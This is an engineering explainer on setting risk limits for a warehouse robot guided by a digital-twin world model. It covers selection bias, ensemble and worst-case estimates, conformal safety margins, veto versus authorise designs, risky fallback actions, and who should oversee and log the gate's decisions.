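A risk estimate can authorise an action only after someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. The simplest rule compares what the agent stands to gain with what it might lose. If the agent gains G by acting, loses L if harm follows, and gains nothing by staying put, acting pays on average when

G − rL > 0, or r < G / L

where r is the probability of harm. In the loading bay, a crossing is worth 1 unit and an accident costs 100, so the limit is 1%. The lowest of the twin's ten estimates is typically 0.7%, and a gate that simply compared the two figures would let the robot go.

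### Correcting for the choice among ten

The robot should correct the 0.7% for the optimizer's curse before comparing it with the limit. With ten equally risky crossings and independent errors of about a factor of two, the lowest estimate is typically too low by a factor of 2^1.54, or about 2.9. Multiplying 0.7% by 2.9 gives 2%, twice the limit, so the robot should refuse. The builder could get the same result by leaving the estimates alone and lowering the limit to about 0.34% whenever the robot picks the lowest of ten estimates.

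The factor of 2.9 applies only under those assumptions. If one crossing really is much safer than the rest, this correction may wrongly reject it. A Bayesian adjustment of the kind Smith and Winkler use is more flexible. It moves each estimate back towards the typical risk in the bay, here 2%, by this fraction of the distance on a logarithmic scale:

σ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here σ is the typical error of the estimates and τ is the typical spread of the true risks. On the base-2 scale, a value of 1 means a factor of two. If the true risks don't differ, τ is 0 and the estimate moves all the way back to 2%. If they typically differ by a factor of two, it moves halfway, to about 1.2%, and the robot should still refuse. If they differ by a factor of eight, it moves only a tenth of the way, to about 0.8%, and the robot can cross. The builder needs records of real crossings to estimate σ and τ, because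 the twin's rollouts contain the errors the adjustment is meant to correct.

### Harm that is permanent or falls on others

A warehouse can replace a dropped crate, and over a year the gains from successful crossings can offset the losses. An injury is different, partly because the robot can't undo it, whereas it can nearly always stop waiting. This gives waiting a value that the simple rule leaves out. Suppose crossing now carries a risk of 0.8%, for an expected gain of 0.2 units, and waiting half a minute loses 0.1 units. There is an even chance that the forklift will have left by then, which would lower the risk to 0.1% and raise the expected gain from crossing to 0.9 units. Otherwise the risk is 1.5% and the robot doesn't cross. Waiting is worth half of 0.9 units, minus 0.1, or 0.35 units, so the robot should wait even though the risk of crossing now is within the limit.

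A serious injury is also a much larger loss. If it counts as a million units, the limit on its probability falls to one in a million. By the rule of three, establishing a bound that low takes 3 million harmless rollouts per candidate, or about 50 minutes of computing for all ten candidates, and the bound still doesn't account for model discrepancy. A few seconds of simulation therefore can't justify an action that might kill someone. Most of the protection has to come from other measures, such as moving so slowly that a collision wouldn't injure anyone.

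The rule also has a fault when the harm falls on other people, because it adds up the warehouse's gain and the worker's injury as if both belonged to the same person. If the crate were worth ten times as much, the robot could impose ten times the risk on a worker who gets nothing from the delivery. A builder can prevent this by separately capping the risk to any one person, however large the gain. The cap should cover a whole shift, because 100 crossings with a risk of 0.01% each add up to about 1%.

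Builders should probably not set such caps alone. The University of Bath's *New Institute for Policy Research policy brief calls for stronger safeguards* (2026) summarises recommendations for digital twins of buildings and infrastructure. The brief calls on governments and standards bodies to clarify who is accountable and to reserve the strictest rules for uses where a wrong output could kill people, cut off essential services or irreversibly damage heritage sites.

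### Adding caution to the estimate

To allow for errors in the twin, developers can train several models on different samples of the data and run each crossing in all of them. If five models put the risk at 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.7% and 2.5%, the average is 0.94%, which passes the 1% limit, but a cautious gate would use the highest estimate and block the crossing. Such disagreement often means that the models had little data on the situation. However, Chen and colleagues warn that the size of the spread depends on design choices such as the models' architecture. The spread reflects uncertainty in the models, not how much the real outcome could vary.

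Agreement between models can also be misleading. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 recorded drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The predictions in the zone were wrong, but disagreement within an ensemble stayed low across the whole area because the training data contained no slippery zone that could make the predictions diverge. Five twins of the loading bay that all assume a dry floor would likewise agree even if the floor were wet.

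A second approach penalises or forbids states unlike those in the data. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) describes a planner that draws an ellipsoid around the model's internal representations of recorded situations and requires every predicted state to stay inside it. This constraint is stricter than a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh. But it works only if the model's representation captures the unfamiliar feature. For example, a camera-based model may represent wet and dry concrete almost identically in poor light.

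A third approach takes the worst case over all plausible parameters. If the floor's friction coefficient could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, the robot accepts a crossing only if it passes at every value in that range. This covers the error that the five dry-floor twins share, provided the builder's range includes the true value. But a robot that always prepares for several worst cases at once may never cross, even when the combination is rare. If the wettest floor, the slowest driver and the heaviest crate each have a 1 in 20 chance and are independent, all three occur together once in 8,000 crossings. Chen and colleagues describe a compromise in which the plan has to be safe for a range of outcomes with a chosen total probability, such as 95%.

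Cao and Bansal adjust the range to how wrong the model has recently been. Their filter repeats five steps while the robot moves.

1. The world model predicts the next state.
2. The filter compares the prediction with the state it infers from the next camera image, and stores the distance between them.
3. It draws a ball around its next prediction, with a radius based on the stored errors.
4. It searches the ball for the state with the worst safety score.
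5. If that score is too low, a fallback policy takes over.

The errors rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle that it hit under the earlier methods. Cao and Bansal also report significantly fewer failures than with earlier filters, in simulation and on hardware, with no drop in completed tasks. The slippery-car test suits their method because the car has time to measure its errors before it reaches the obstacle. The forklift, however, might first touch the wet patch when the driver is already braking for the robot. The filter partly allows for this by starting with the ball at its largest radius and shrinking it as data come in.

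### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods set a safety margin directly from recorded errors. The split-conformal version uses cases that nobody used to fit the model. Suppose the builder records nine crossings and subtracts the real smallest gap between the robot and the forklift from the gap that the twin predicted. In order, the differences in centimetres are

−3, −1, 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15

A positive number means that the twin predicted too much room. With n recorded cases and an accepted miss rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest difference, where

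k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a miss rate of 20%, k is 8 and the margin is 9 cm. For 10%, k is 9 and the margin is 15 cm. If the robot has to keep at least 30 cm from the forklift, the gate should require a predicted gap of at least 45 cm for a 10% miss rate.

This reasoning does not depend on physics. If the next crossing is like the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It exceeds 15 cm only if it is the largest, which has a probability of 1 in 10.

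For a miss rate of 5%, k would be 10, but there are only nine cases. *Pixels to Proofs* sets the margin to infinity when this happens, so no action passes. Lin and colleagues use the largest recorded value instead, which always gives a threshold but no longer supports the stated rate. A miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 cases, and 0.1% requires 999. *Pixels to Proofs* divides the accepted failure rate among the steps of a plan, so a long plan can need 999 cases even for a modest target. For example, an overall rate of 10% over 100 steps leaves 0.1% for each step.

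The choice of recorded cases also determines which error the threshold limits. Lin and colleagues calibrate DreamGuard on safe runs, which limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee a limit on how many harmful actions get through. To get that limit, the builder has to calibrate on runs that ended in harm.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies a risk threshold to a robot arm tilting an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle could be empty or full of rice, and the robot was not supposed to spill any. A world model simulated the next 16 steps, and the robot carried on only if the highest predicted chance of a spill was below the threshold. Otherwise it switched to a fallback plan.

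A threshold chosen by intuition could have failed badly. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that used only camera images put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. When the threshold was set from 50 runs that ended in spills, the failure rate came close to the 12% target, but the robot could make only 18% to 60% of the harmless pours, depending on the version of the system. A robot that can't tell whether a bottle is full has to refuse many empty ones too, and calibration can't supply that information. When the model also had data from a touch sensor, it wrongly rated only one of the spills as unlikely.

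A 12% failure rate may be tolerable when a failure spills rice, but not when it injures a person. Fifty calibration runs can't support a target failure rate below about 2%. A 0.1% target would need 999 runs, which isn't feasible if each one means staging a collision.

### When the robot's choices break the guarantee

The conformal guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means shuffling the new cases among the recorded ones would not change any probabilities. Even when this assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across all cases. If one day in ten is wet, a margin that covers 95% of errors on dry days and only 45% on wet days still covers 90% overall.

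The robot can break the assumption by choosing which crossing to make. Suppose the builder recorded crossings picked at random and set a margin that each error has a 10% chance of exceeding. If the robot then compares ten crossings with the same real gap and takes the one with the largest predicted gap, it also takes the one with the largest error. If the errors are independent, the chance that this error exceeds the margin is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

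The builder can fix much of this by letting the robot choose crossings during calibration and recording errors only for the ones it picks. The new margin may change which crossings the robot picks, so the builder has to repeat the check. The builder also has to repeat it if developers let the robot drive faster because it now has a gate.

Another remedy is to keep adjusting the margin during use. The adaptive method that Cao and Bansal use tends to widen it after an error that falls outside and narrow it after one that falls inside. Over T steps, the actual miss rate differs from the target α by at most

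(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (Tλ)

where λ controls how fast the margin adapts. This holds for any sequence of errors, including ones caused by the robot's own choices. With α at 10% and λ at 0.05, the difference is at most 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, which is one crossing at ten steps a second, it could be 19 points, so the guarantee is of little use for a single crossing. The misses could also all occur when the forklift is close.

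Cao and Bansal use recorded runs to cap the radius of their ball, which keeps the search away from physically meaningless states. Their combined guarantee therefore again depends on new runs resembling the recorded ones. If a wet floor causes larger errors than any in the records, the ball can't grow enough to cover them.

*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) calibrates decisions instead of predictions, and proves bounds on their risk over a finite period. It tests the method in three simulations, including one of a robot navigating with data from the Stanford Drone Dataset. The method relies on feedback, so it works when the agent can observe small losses as it acts, such as delays or close passes, but it doesn't help if the first loss a robot observes is a collision with a person.

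### Advise, veto or authorise

A builder also has to choose how much power to give the twin. It may only advise, leaving the decision to the agent or a person. It may have a veto, so that it can stop an action but can't overrule other safety checks. Or it may authorise an action that another check would stop, such as letting the robot pass a worker at a distance where its proximity sensor would normally halt it.

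Advice can do harm even when someone else makes the decision, because people can take the absence of a warning as reassurance. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) cites an external validation in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning tool, missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. Because the tool only supported clinicians' decisions, hospitals oversaw it themselves, and it had no clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration.

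Giving the twin only a veto limits the damage from a bad twin. Suppose the proximity sensor stops 95% of dangerous crossings and the twin detects 80% of them. If the twin can only veto, a dangerous crossing goes ahead only when both miss it. That happens 1% of the time if they fail independently, and at most 5% of the time even if the twin fails whenever the sensor does. If the twin can overrule the sensor, 20% get through. These figures assume that the robot proposes the same crossings as before, which may not hold once a wrong veto has made it choose again. The consequence engine, which Winfield describes on Robohub as a "governor", can only veto.

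The main objection to a veto is that it makes agents less useful. If a gate wrongly stops 5% of harmless actions, it interrupts 64% of harmless tasks that take 20 actions. Lin and colleagues therefore count a whole safe run as a false alarm if any step in it triggers one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) identifies one cause of wrongful vetoes. If a model represents a safe state and an unsafe one identically, a filter calibrated to rarely accept a failure has to refuse both. Of the three designs compared, one with a separate encoder for safety information confused such states least, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. A builder who gets too many vetoes should therefore try to give the gate better information before raising its limit.

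Refusing to act can also cause harm. Srivastava and Bunge (2026), in *Digital Twins Are Not Enough. We Need Decision Twins*, compare a city that evacuates for a flood that never comes with a city that doesn't evacuate and suffers severe damage. A twin that can only veto actions wouldn't help the second city, because it can't start an evacuation.

For the loading bay, a veto with a narrow exception seems best. The twin could raise the robot's speed from 0.5 to 1 m/s when nobody is within 10 m, because a person has approved that exception in advance. It should never be able to switch off the proximity sensor. Chen and colleagues regard the wider problem of dividing authority between people, agents and automatic systems as unsolved. They point out that requiring a person to approve every action is too slow for real-time operation, while unrestricted action is inappropriate when the model's validity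 is uncertain.

### The risk of the fallback action

The 1% limit assumes that staying put is safe. If the fallback action has its own probability of harm, r_f, and that harm costs the same as an accident during the crossing, acting is better when

r < r_f + G / L

At the edge of the bay, r_f is close to zero and the limit stays at 1%. But if the robot has stopped in the forklift's path, where its chance of being hit is 0.2% per second, waiting 20 s for a person carries a risk of about 4%. The limit then rises to 5%, which allows the robot to finish the crossing at a risk of 1.5%. A gate with a fixed limit of 1% would make it wait in the forklift's path, even though waiting there is riskier than crossing.

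This rule becomes more permissive once the robot has got into trouble, so the gate also has to keep it out of places with no good way to stop. The safety score in Cao and Bansal's filter is meant to do this. For a state s, it is

V(s) = min(margin now, best V available from the next state)

The margin is negative in a failure state. V is the lowest margin the robot will reach even if it behaves as safely as possible from now on. Once V is negative, no fallback can prevent the failure, so the filter has to intervene before then.

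Cao and Bansal's filter learns both V and its fallback policy inside the world model. If that model simulates a dry floor and the real floor is wet, the filter will overestimate how well the robot can brake, both when triggering the fallback and when carrying it out. The builder should test the fallback separately, for instance by measuring emergency stops on a wet floor.

Stopping can be risky for software agents too. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old format and some in the new, so that neither version of the program can read them all. Before the agent starts, the builder should check that it can either finish the move or restore the original database.

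### A procedure for the person responsible

The University of Bath's summary recommends that the owners of physical assets remain clearly responsible for safety-critical decisions. For the loading bay, this means naming one person to decide four things before the robot uses the gate.

1. Which actions need a check. The list should include anything that could injure someone, that the agent can't undo, or that affects people outside the organisation, as well as any action the agent can't classify. Each kind of action needs a limit, a fallback and a cap on the total risk per shift. The agent must not be able to change them.

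2. Who may override the gate. Anyone in the bay should be able to stop the robot. Only a named person should be able to release a blocked action, one at a time and with a written reason. According to Cognizant, Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

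3. What to log. Srivastava and Bunge propose a "decision receipt", written at the time, which records what someone decided, who authorised it and why, with links to the evidence. For the robot, it should contain the copied state, the versions of the twin and the policy, the limit, the action taken and the outcome. It should also list every candidate with its estimate, because nobody can correct for selection later without knowing how many there were. If someone later finds a mistake in the twin's floor map, the log should keep the faulty map alongside the corrected one. Article 26 requires organisations to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but rare harms call for longer, since telling a 0.1% risk from a 0.2% risk would take more than five months of crossings.

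4. When to withdraw the twin. The person responsible should suspend it after any serious harm that it failed to predict, after a change to the robot, sensors or bay that nobody has tested, and whenever divergence monitoring shows a lasting error. Near misses can provide a numerical trigger. If the twin predicted 20 close passes in 500 crossings and the robot had 35, chance alone would produce a count that high less than once in 500 times, provided the crossings are independent.

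The robot also needs rules that work without the twin, such as crossing only at walking pace and only when the forklift is parked. If the developers raised its speed because it had a gate, the speed has to come back down when the gate is withdrawn.
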